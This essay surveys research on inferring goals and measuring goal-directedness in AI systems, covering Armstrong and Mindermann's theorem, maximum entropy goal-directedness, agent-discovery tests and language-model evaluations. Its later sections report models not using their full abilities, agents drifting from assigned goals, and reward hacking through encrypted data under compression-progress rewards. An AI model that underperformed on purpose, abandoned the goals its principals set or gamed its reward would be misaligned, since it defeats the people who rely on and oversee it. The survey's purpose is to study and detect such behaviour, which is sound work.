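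Kosoy's attempt to make this precise also failed. She conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two utility functions, the two must be equivalent in a certain local sense. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she agreed that a utility function can be set to zero after some action the policy never takes. The policy is still ideal, but the original and modified functions differ on everything that could follow that action. The positive half of her programme, the claim that a high score points to one goal, is therefore still unproved.

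### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity isn't enough to infer what people want from their behaviour. They split behaviour into a reward R, which represents what someone wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy and so contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

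Without restrictions on the planner, every reward is compatible with every policy, because for any reward some planner produces that policy. A helper that doesn't know the reward can do badly. Suppose it has to put someone in one of two rooms and has no idea which she prefers. Either choice could be the worst possible one, and even a coin toss risks half the worst expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever policy the helper follows, some reward makes its loss at least half the maximum.

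One would expect a preference for short descriptions to help, as it does in much of science. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that three absurd pairs are always about as short as the shortest compatible pair:

- **Indifferent planner, zero reward.** The planner ignores the reward and always produces π.
- **Greedy planner, behaviour-copying reward.** The planner takes whichever action pays most at once, and the reward pays for doing what π does.
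- **Anti-greedy planner, negated reward.** The planner takes whichever action pays least, and the reward penalises doing what π does.

The proof starts by applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair, which produces the policy and takes one short instruction. A few more short instructions then build each of the absurd pairs from the policy. Each absurd pair is therefore at most a constant longer than the shortest compatible pair, provided that the programming language expresses these instructions briefly.

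A fourth construction is more worrying because it starts from the right answer. Suppose (p, R) describes a person correctly, so that R is what she wants and p is how she pursues it. The planner −p does for any reward what p would do for its opposite, so (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and its description is longer by only about two minus signs. The same problem arose in our calculation of agents and devices when we allowed error rates above one half.

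Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is much longer than the absurd ones. They don't prove this, but they argue that a reasonable pair has to specify which behaviour is a mistake. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to classify this as a bias and specify its size for each product, and people from different cultures, or the same person on different days, judge such cases differently.

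One can object that a human brain may work by planning towards rewards. If so, the reasonable pair might be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, and the absurd pairs would be slightly longer because they contain it. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence doesn't exclude this, since a pair can be complex without anything simpler generating the same behaviour. But the pair with both signs reversed would still be about as simple as the reasonable one, so simplicity alone would give us no good reason to prefer what someone wants to its exact opposite.

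### The agent with three buttons

An earlier forum post by Armstrong, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, gives a small example. An agent called H can press button B(0) or button B(1), and only an outsider can press a third button, X. H presses B(0) on every turn until someone presses X, and then it presses B(1). Another press of X switches it back. After a fixed number of turns, H shuts off.

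Suppose H runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the fourth. H presses B(0) four times and B(1) six times. There are three natural candidates for its reward:

| Reward | What it pays for | What pressing X does to H | H's total | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(0) | Pressing B(0) | Overrides its wishes, like forced brain surgery | 4 out of 10 | Never press X |
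| R(1) | Pressing B(1) | Frees it, as from a tiresome social duty | 6 out of 10 | Press X once, before the first turn |
| R(2) | Pressing B(0) or B(1), depending on the setting of X | Changes which button it enjoys | 10 out of 10 | Anything |

We know H's complete program, so no further fact about its behaviour could decide between the two accounts. Description length doesn't decide between them either. Each account has to mention X once, either in the planner ("acts on its wishes unless someone has pressed X") or in the reward ("wants B(1) after someone has pressed X"), and moving this clause hardly changes the total length. The choice still matters to anyone who wants to help H. If H's reward is R(0) and the helper assumes R(1), H gets 0 instead of 10.

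A commenter replied that H has no values at all, any more than a pen whose tip retracts when someone presses a button. The methods above support that answer, because H is easy to describe as a device and its policy is so short that its g is about zero. Armstrong responded that many human values behave like H, because considerations of doubtful relevance sway them. He also gave an example that nobody would dismiss as being like a pen, a chess program that protects its bishops. He asked whether the program's goal is to keep its bishops or to win, in which case it overrates them.

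In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a test for manipulation. An AI overrides a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves that reward badly. For H, pressing X is an override under R(0) and harmless under R(2), so we must know the reward before we can apply the test. They also note that the test has no natural zero point, since an AI that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding her reward function.

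### The assumptions that separate the two results

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy cites Armstrong and Mindermann and says she argues the opposite. Her mathematics doesn't conflict with theirs, though, because it rests on different assumptions about the planner and about which quantity should be small.

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, whereas Kosoy's definition has no separate planner. It gives a goal credit only to the extent that simple policies fail to achieve it as well as the agent does. Suppose we say that a strong chess program's goal is to lose. A very simple program that resigns immediately achieves that goal better, so this interpretation gets no credit. If the reward is always zero, every policy does equally well, including the simplest, so that interpretation gets no credit either.

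Armstrong and Mindermann also treat complexity differently from Kosoy. They add the description lengths of the planner and the reward, and moving the policy from one to the other hardly changes the total. Kosoy subtracts the description length of the goal and beliefs from that of the policy, so the difference disappears if the goal simply encodes the policy.

Her hope needs both assumptions. Without a penalty on complicated rewards, the behaviour-copying reward would fit any behaviour, even if we assumed rational pursuit. If we penalised complicated rewards but allowed any planner, the indifferent planner with a zero reward would score best, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, because no reward is simpler than zero. They also consider requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex. That excludes the three absurd pairs, but a combination that uses one of them in some states and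 another in the rest can still meet the requirement.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that their result still holds under two complexity measures that add running time, or its logarithm, to program length. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy. A simple greedy planner is slower because it runs the policy once for each possible action, but a planner with access to the reward's source code can detect that the reward is computed from the policy and run the policy only once.

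Kosoy's restriction on planning is thus what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about rationality or likely rewards that can't be inferred from behaviour. They think people must share such assumptions, since we constantly judge what others want and our judgments often agree.

Suppose a chess program plays to win until someone presses X and then plays to lose, and someone has pressed X in half its games. If we say that its goal is always to win, it succeeds only about half the time, and a simpler, mediocre program could match it. If we say that its goal changes with X, it succeeds in nearly every game, and only a strong program could match it. The clause about X adds about the same complexity to the goal and the policy, so the second interpretation gets the higher g. Under the assumption, Kosoy's measure therefore favours the view that pressing X changed the program's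 goal in such cases, even if the truth is closer to forced brain surgery.

### Inferring rewards without assuming rationality

Even a correct assumption about the planner leaves some rewards indistinguishable. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), if we know the environment, the discount rate and exactly how someone's errors depend on the stakes, behaviour still determines the reward only up to a "potential", a number assigned to each state. Adding the next state's discounted potential to the reward and subtracting the current state's potential leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

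For example, room 1 could have a potential of 10 and room 2 a potential of 0, with γ = 0.9. The original reward, which was 1 for each step that ends in room 1, then becomes 0 for staying there, 10 for arriving and −10 for leaving. A robot with this reward behaves as before, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether it values being in room 1 or only arriving.

Economists face the same problem in models of choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, without further restrictions, behaviour can't reveal a person's discount rate, rewards and beliefs all at once. One remedy is to fix one reward in each state. The two-room world has four rewards, one for each action in each room, but a policy that chooses partly at random has only two free numbers, the probability of staying in each room. If we set the reward for staying to zero in both rooms, and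 know the discount rate and beliefs, we can recover the other two rewards. Their values depend on the zeros we chose, and those zeros don't show that the robot is indifferent to staying.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies which actions an AI could take in new conditions under any goal and world model consistent with its past behaviour, rather than trying to recover a single such pair. This may be enough for a safety tester if all the possible actions are acceptable.

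Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, infer rewards without assuming that people are rational, or irrational in any particular way. They train a model to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples paired with the correct rewards. The behaviour can be clumsy, or a gesture that only indicates a goal. They prove that, with enough data, the method does as well on average as any method could, as long as new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the examples. It came close to the highest possible score on an earlier test with suboptimal behaviour, and it performed well on tasks where simulated robot arms reached for objects or picked them up and placed them.

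This is a real advance on guessing a planner. Schwarzer and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a wrong model of how people plan almost always leads to wrong rewards, and that even tiny errors in that model can cause enormous errors in the reward when actions vary continuously. But their method still depends on a normative assumption, which is now in the labels. If the training examples label agents like H with R(0), the trained model will learn to output R(0), and likewise for R(1). Engineers know the right label for a robot arm because they set its task, but there may be no one who can supply the right label for a person's deepest values or for an AI system whose goals nobody chose.

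The method also assumes there is a reward to find. It returns a prediction for any behaviour, even a stone's, so a tester would first need another way to decide whether the system has a goal.

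## Requiring actions to influence the goal

We can also exclude trivial systems by looking at cause and effect. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) requires that a system's actions make a difference to the goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead requires that the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A stone should fail both requirements, but whether it fails the first depends on how we model it.

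### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues start from a causal model, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The model's variables are the side the cheese is on, the direction the mouse moves, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The user picks one variable as a possible decision, here the mouse's movement, and a utility function the decision might serve, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

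The next step is to work out how the mouse would behave if it were pursuing that utility. It might be skilful or clumsy, so there is no single prediction. For each average utility that some policy can achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, meaning the one with the highest entropy. Any further regularity would be an assumption that the goal doesn't justify. In the mouse example, every policy in this set makes the probability of an action proportional to

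exp(β × expected utility of the action).

At β = 0, the mouse chooses at random. As β rises above zero, it goes to the cheese more reliably, and as β falls below zero, it avoids the cheese more reliably.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the margin by which the best of these policies out-predicts a random guess:

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( ln π′(d | x) − ln(1/m) ) ].

π is the policy we observe, and the maximum is over all policies π′ in the set. The sum is over the system's decisions. For each decision, d is the action the system takes, x is what it observes beforehand, and m is the number of actions available. E is the average over the situations and actions that π produces.

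If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best predictor has β = ln 2, which gives the cheese the same probability. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best predictor gives every move a probability of 1, and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. We can treat these scores as evidence that the mouse is pursuing the cheese. After ten trials, the record of a mouse that always goes to the cheese is 1,024 times as probable if it is pursuing the cheese as it is if it moves at random. For the 80 per cent mouse, the typical factor is about 7.

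### Three proved properties and a missing sign

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the measure:

- **Scale.** Multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged.
- **Bounds.** The score is never negative, and a policy that chooses uniformly at random scores zero. The highest possible score is the sum of ln m over all decisions, and a policy reaches it if it is the only best policy or the only worst one.
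- **Influence.** If the decisions have no causal path to the utility, the score is zero.

An existing method of inferring rewards lacks the first property because it fixes β at 1. For a mouse that always reaches the cheese, the method gives an average log probability of −0.13 with utilities of +1 and −1, but −0.018 if we double them, so the mouse appears to care more about the same goal. MEG avoids this because doubling the utilities just halves the best β.

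The second property limits comparisons between tasks. A mouse with one choice between two directions can't score above 0.69, while a game player that makes 40 decisions among 30 moves could score up to 136. The difference reflects how many chances each system has to show a goal, so it doesn't mean that the game player wants to win 200 times as much as the mouse wants cheese.

The multiplier in the first property can be negative, so reversing the goal doesn't change the score either. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely a performance is to be an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent success. But they also offer a signed variant, in which the score is negative if the policy earns less than a random one, so the mouse that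 avoids cheese gets −0.69.

The signed variant is better for a tester. The signed scores below are for a single step in the two-room world, with a utility of 1 for ending in room 1 and 0 for room 2. We expected the reward minimiser to value something other than room 1, and its signed scores are −0.69 for room 1 and 0.69 for room 2.

| System | Starts in either room equally often | Always starts in room 1 |
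|---|---|---|
| Best policy for room 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Wire that passes on the best policy's choices | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Reward minimiser | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Always stays | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always switches | 0 | −0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |

With both starting rooms, every verdict is as expected except the one on the wire. No measure of behaviour alone can distinguish the wire from the system whose choices it passes on. A working thermostat in a room that is cold half the time also scores 0.69 for a comfortable temperature, and one stuck on "heat" scores zero.

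But if the robot always starts in room 1, a policy of never moving scores as high as the best policy. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations a system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to spend their time in different places.

### Scoring a system whose goal we don't know

Often the person measuring has no particular goal in mind. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown way. They then compute the score for every utility function in a class and report the highest score. For the mouse, the class could be all utility functions on whether it gets the cheese. Because scale doesn't matter, there are only three to try: one that ranks getting the cheese higher, one that ranks missing it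 higher, and one that ranks them equally.

Allowing more utility functions can only raise the score, and allowing too many makes the measure uninformative. If utility can depend directly on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, as it did with the behaviour-copying reward. MacDermott and colleagues therefore exclude actions from the variables that determine utility. They add that scoring a language model for goals about the text it writes would tell us little, because that text is its action.

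Leaving the actions out of the utility function isn't always enough. Suppose utility in the two-room world may depend on both the starting room and the final room, which together reveal whether the robot stayed or switched. A utility function that gives 1 when the robot ends where it began then raises the score of "always stay" from 0 to 0.69. The user has to check that the remaining variables don't reveal the actions.

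If the class of candidate goals is too narrow, we may make the opposite error and miss a goal that nobody thought to measure. One theorem shows that this is less likely for distant goals. If a system's actions today can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, it scores at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. We can therefore detect a long-term goal by testing for goals about earlier states, but we can't tell from the score whether the system wants those earlier states for their own sake.

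MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The goal square gives a reward of 10, the cliff squares −10 and the others −1. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal region from one square to four and scored each version's best policy, both for the actual reward and for the best-fitting utility that a small neural network could find.

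| Squares in the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal generally gives a lower score, because more policies achieve it and success is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best utility stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that includes only those squares predicts its path better than the actual reward does. With a goal of one square, the search found a utility that fits worse than the actual reward, because the search can get stuck and guarantees only a lower bound on the best score.

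In the other experiment, the agent followed the best policy but took a random action some of the time. With 10 per cent random actions, it scored 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility found. With 50 per cent, it scored 0.20 and 2.9. The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for an agent that chooses well nine times out of ten. This is probably because the policies in the maximum entropy set make mistakes less often when they would lose more reward, whereas this agent was as likely to act randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else. An agent that makes mistakes can therefore score low for its actual goal if it doesn't make the serious ones less often.

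### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard use three cases to argue that measures of this kind do not distinguish having a goal from being unable to fail at it. In the maze without cheese, every policy earns the same utility. The maximum entropy set therefore contains only the most random policy, a coin toss, and the mouse scores zero whatever it does.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept this result but question its meaning. Zero is also the highest score any behaviour can get in that maze, so they say that all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But the score compares predictions with chance, so zero means that the cheese hypothesis predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than chance, which is the right result when there is no cheese to find. Their point would be a problem if we instead ranked each mouse against the best mouse in the same maze.

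The stone is a harder case than either paper suggests. If we give it only one possible action, its score is ln 1 = 0. But we could instead represent its movement as a variable with the values left, right and stay. Pushing the stone towards the cheese would get it there, so its movement affects the goal and the theorem about influence doesn't apply. The stone always stays, so it always misses the cheese. The most random policy that always misses the cheese stays half the time and moves the wrong way half the time. It therefore gives "stay" a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/3 under a uniformly random policy. The score is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, or −0.41 with the sign, so by this measure the stone counts as avoiding the cheese.

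The stone scores even higher when the goal concerns its location. "Stay" is the only optimal policy for the goal of being in the middle, so the stone gets the highest possible score for that goal, ln 3 = 1.10. Varying the starting point fixes this. In the two-room world, a robot that never moves scores zero for room 1 once it starts in each room equally often. A tester using this measure should therefore either give the stone no options or observe it from several starting points.

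In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. All policies therefore earn the same utility for reaching the black hole, which is all that the proof of the theorem about influence requires, so the score for that goal is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the theorem covers this case, because the mouse's choice leads to different intermediate states, but those states don't change this utility. If utility may also depend on the side from which the mouse enters, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69. That score is for entering from the left, and it isn't evidence that the mouse has the goal of reaching the black hole.

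### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more broadly that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. One reason is that several descriptions of a goal can fit the same behaviour, as with the tennis player. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, now or later. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by searching for yellow things needn't have any idea of cheese.

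Experiments can settle some of these questions. For example, we can put yellow soap on one side and white cheese on the other, and see which description better predicts the mouse's choice. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, no experiment can distinguish them, but anyone who only wants to predict the mouse can use either.

Their argument about several agents is stronger. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese, and each reacts to what the other does at that moment. Each mouse's action then helps cause the other's, and the causal models in MacDermott and colleagues' measure don't allow such cycles. We can remove the cycle by letting each mouse react to the other's previous move. But the best move for one mouse may still depend on whether the other's retreat is a bluff, and the work needed to solve such problems can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.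 This is a serious practical limit because many AI systems now work alongside people and other AI systems.

Rajcic and Søgaard also reject attempts to find goals inside a system. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) looks for a definition that is easier to compute and tries it in small decision problems. Rajcic and Søgaard describe its method as training a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. To challenge this approach, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and tested whether another classifier could identify the task from a network's weights. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about AI agents, since the networks took no actions and the classifier was given only raw weights. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the type of classifier may explain the failure.

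The two sides disagree less than the word "objectively" suggests. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and they warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals. Once the user has fixed the variables, the class of utilities and the starting conditions, anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same number. So the objection succeeds against a score reported as a property of the system alone, but not against one reported together with these choices.

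Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such scores can be useful, but they would rather simulate agents in realistic settings and watch for features such as persistence. They admit that these settings may go out of date as people find new uses for AI. The simulations would also require judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as persistence.

### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It reduces the flow as well as any plug could, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They argue that a measure based on how far a goal compresses behaviour, like Orseau and colleagues' measure, can wrongly classify the rock as an agent because it uses only the system's actual behaviour.

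In their version of the mouse example, the floor is icy. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way 75 per cent of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice should choose left.

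The test changes one mechanism at a time, such as the ice or the location of the cheese, and checks whether the mouse's rule for choosing changes. It can also separate goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy and learn about every change, and that the experimenter can alter any mechanism.

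A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But if the designers had known about the device, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, although the thermostat alone isn't. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. If we train the robot to prefer room 1 and then swap the effects of "stay" and "switch", it will leave room 1 and remain in room 2. A robot trained after the swap would learn to choose "switch" in room 1 and "stay" in room 2.

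This fits the ordinary view that a calculator's purpose belongs to the people who made or use it. But any tool adapts if we include its maker. A doorstop and the carpenter who cuts it to fit the door would pass together, even though only the carpenter adapts. To find out whether a finished AI system has goals of its own, a safety tester has to test it without its training process. Some systems would pass, since a person or a language model can read that the controls are reversed and act accordingly.

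Adaptation alone doesn't show that a system has a goal either. The larger-remainder rule, which compares the later digits of each action's chance of success, also changes its choices when the effects of its actions change. It would count as an agent that cares about the next state, although it has no preference about where it ends up. The proof excludes this rule by assuming that agents choose the best policy. A tester can't assume that about an unknown system, so they also have to check that the new choices serve the supposed goal.

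The test can reveal influence that a simpler analysis misses. Researchers had proposed rewarding a content recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than for actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such models from past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommended content, the model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The system may therefore still influence users in a goal-directed way.

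MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, criticise it because it gives only a yes or no answer, and because that answer can change when the modeller redraws the same situation. For example, the icy mouse counts as an agent only if the diagram has separate variables for the mechanisms. Their own score is the same with or without those variables, but it doesn't test what happens when the mechanisms change. They suggest combining the two approaches by recalculating the score after each change, but leave this to future work.

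A related test changes the outcome instead of the mechanism. According to *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), a system intended an outcome, to a first approximation, if it changes its behaviour once that outcome is certain. For example, suppose a user tells GPT-4 that he is having a heart attack, and it tells him to call an ambulance. If it gives different advice when he adds that an ambulance is on its way, it intended him to call one. A system that always replies "call an ambulance" fails the test. A thermostat passes because it switches off when another heater keeps the room warm, so this test and that of Kenton and colleagues give different results for thermostats.

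### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

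A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks. With block heights between 5 and 10 centimetres, a random pair averages 15 centimetres. If the model measures blocks well enough to average 16.8 but its towers average only 16.2, its score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.67.

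To estimate each model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested it on separate subtasks. In one, it only had to find the height of a single block. It could measure as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the height. They then simulated 10,000 times how a model with those abilities would do if it used them fully. There were four main tasks:

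- **Information gathering.** Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower.
- **Cognitive effort.** Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute.** Build the two towers, although 20 per cent of actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- **Combined.** Do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

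Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took the tests in March and April 2025, with 3, 4 or 5 blocks and 30 runs for each setting. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and on the combined task, but the difference was within the margin of error. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it.

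The clearest sign that the models were not making a full effort was that every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably take several readings, and continued without taking them. The resulting towers were not the best possible.

Everitt and colleagues tested whether longer conversations caused the shortfall by giving the Gemini models the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length explains only part of the shortfall. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order in a test of how often they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not enough for it to reach its full ability.

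This is good evidence that success and effort can differ in these models, but the formula works only if the subtasks measure ability fairly. A model that makes equally little effort on the subtasks and the full task scores 1. A fixed program that measures every block once and stacks the two blocks with the highest readings would also score 1, because it can't take more than one reading per block. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less motivation than large ones, which is plausible for language models but has no meaning for a fixed program.

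Allowing for ability makes the problem of the cheese-craving stone worse, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest it as a possible solution. The stone always misses the cheese and earns −1, while a random choice among left, right and stay earns −1/3 on average. The stone can only stay, so its actual result and its best possible result are both −1, and its score is (−2/3)/(−2/3) = 1. The black hole's score is 0/0, which is undefined. The formula works only for systems we already have reason to treat as agents.

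The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring the blocks carefully. A model that consistently pursued brevity would therefore score low on the block task.

### Later tests of language models

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's actions with its internal representation of its surroundings. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to find its way to a goal square in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and could see the whole grid. Its moves were always optimal in grids without walls and optimal 66.6 per cent of the time in mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference,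 so the model wasn't just following a habit such as moving right.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves went towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned in training that keys bring progress in games. Someone who knew only the stated goal would count these moves as random errors.

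Arghal and colleagues also trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructed map was coarse, but it placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that many errors came from mistaken beliefs rather than a lack of effort. Some of this agreement is probably due to chance, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal in open areas. In mazes, where fewer moves can be right, the figure was only 37.4 per cent. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, and changing the internal activity didn't reliably change its moves. The map is evidence about the model's beliefs, but the researchers haven't shown that it controls the model's choices.

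Other tests examine whether an agent keeps its goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that all the agents it tested drifted further from their assigned goals in long tasks that required adaptation and when they were under pressure to pursue something else. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that more recent agents resisted such pressure well when asked to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. But when they were given the trading record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction.

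An agent that drifts like this would score lower on a measure of its assigned goal, but it could keep a high score on a measure that searches for the best-fitting goal, because it may pursue the new goal as consistently as the old one. To detect drift, a tester therefore needs to score the assigned goal separately and include runs in which the agent takes over another agent's unfinished work.

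## Finding the outcomes that a definition rates highest

To check whether a definition rates terrible outcomes highly, we treat it as an objective, search for whatever scores highest, and ask whether that outcome is worth having. We can't find this problem by testing the definition on stones, wires and thermostats.

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the mistake this test can catch. A designer chooses a measure because some good options seem to score highest on it, but an option the designer didn't imagine scores higher and isn't good.

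Showing that good outcomes score well is weak evidence for a definition, because bad outcomes may score just as well or better. A count of smiling faces, for example, is high for a crowd of happy people, but also for a wall of photographs. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk at Stanford, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a powerful optimiser might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, because smaller smiles leave room for more of them.

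### Compression progress

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes rewarding an agent for learning to describe its experience more briefly. The agent stores everything it observes and keeps improving a compression program. Its reward at each step is the number of bits that the latest improvement saves:

r(t + 1) = C(p(t), h(t + 1)) − C(p(t + 1), h(t + 1)).

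Here h(t + 1) is the agent's history so far, p(t) and p(t + 1) are the old and new compressors, and C is the number of bits each one uses to encode that history. Both compressors must encode the same data, so the agent gets no reward just for receiving data that are easy to compress.

The compression progress definition corrects a flaw in an earlier one. In 1990, Schmidhuber rewarded agents for prediction errors, assuming that a predictor would improve wherever its errors were large. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) describes the resulting "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent keeps watching static because it can never predict what comes next. An agent rewarded for compression progress earns nothing for watching static, or for staying in a dark room, because there is nothing left to learn about the room.

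Schmidhuber gives many examples of good things that score well. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write but shortens the description of every falling apple. A new song is rewarding if it is familiar enough for the listener to pick up its patterns, but not after ten hearings in a row. Jokes connect familiar ideas so that they are shorter to describe together than apart. Schmidhuber also recalls grinning whenever he made progress at juggling.

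Schmidhuber spoke about this idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit. By Yudkowsky's account, he presented better compression of environmental data as the one utility function an AI needs. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that a device could do better than science or art by encrypting a regular stream of data and then revealing the key. With some illustrative numbers, the score rises as follows:

1. The device encrypts a million ones with a random 256-bit key. Without the key, the result looks like a million coin tosses.
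2. The agent records the stream. Its compressor finds no pattern, so storing the stream takes about 1,000,000 bits.
3. The device displays the key.
4. The agent replaces the stream with a program that encrypts a million ones using that key. If the encryption method takes 5,000 bits to describe, the whole program takes about 5,300.
5. The agent receives a reward of about 995,000 bits.

If we add up the rewards over the agent's life, we can see that encrypted data earn close to the highest possible score. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves the space needed to store each observation when it first arrives, minus the space needed to store the whole history at the end. The score is therefore highest for data that look random at first and turn out to be simple, and encrypted data fit that description almost perfectly.

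| A million bits of data | Cost on arrival | Final cost | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | About 20 | About 20 | 0 |
| Static | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Measurements that a new scientific law compresses by half | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Encrypted ones, followed by the key | 1,000,000 | About 5,300 | About 995,000 |

The device may not be able to repeat the trick unchanged. If the old compressor already tries every new key on earlier streams, it does as well as the new compressor when the next key appears, and the agent gets no reward. But the device could use a different encryption method each time, so that the compressor always has something to learn.

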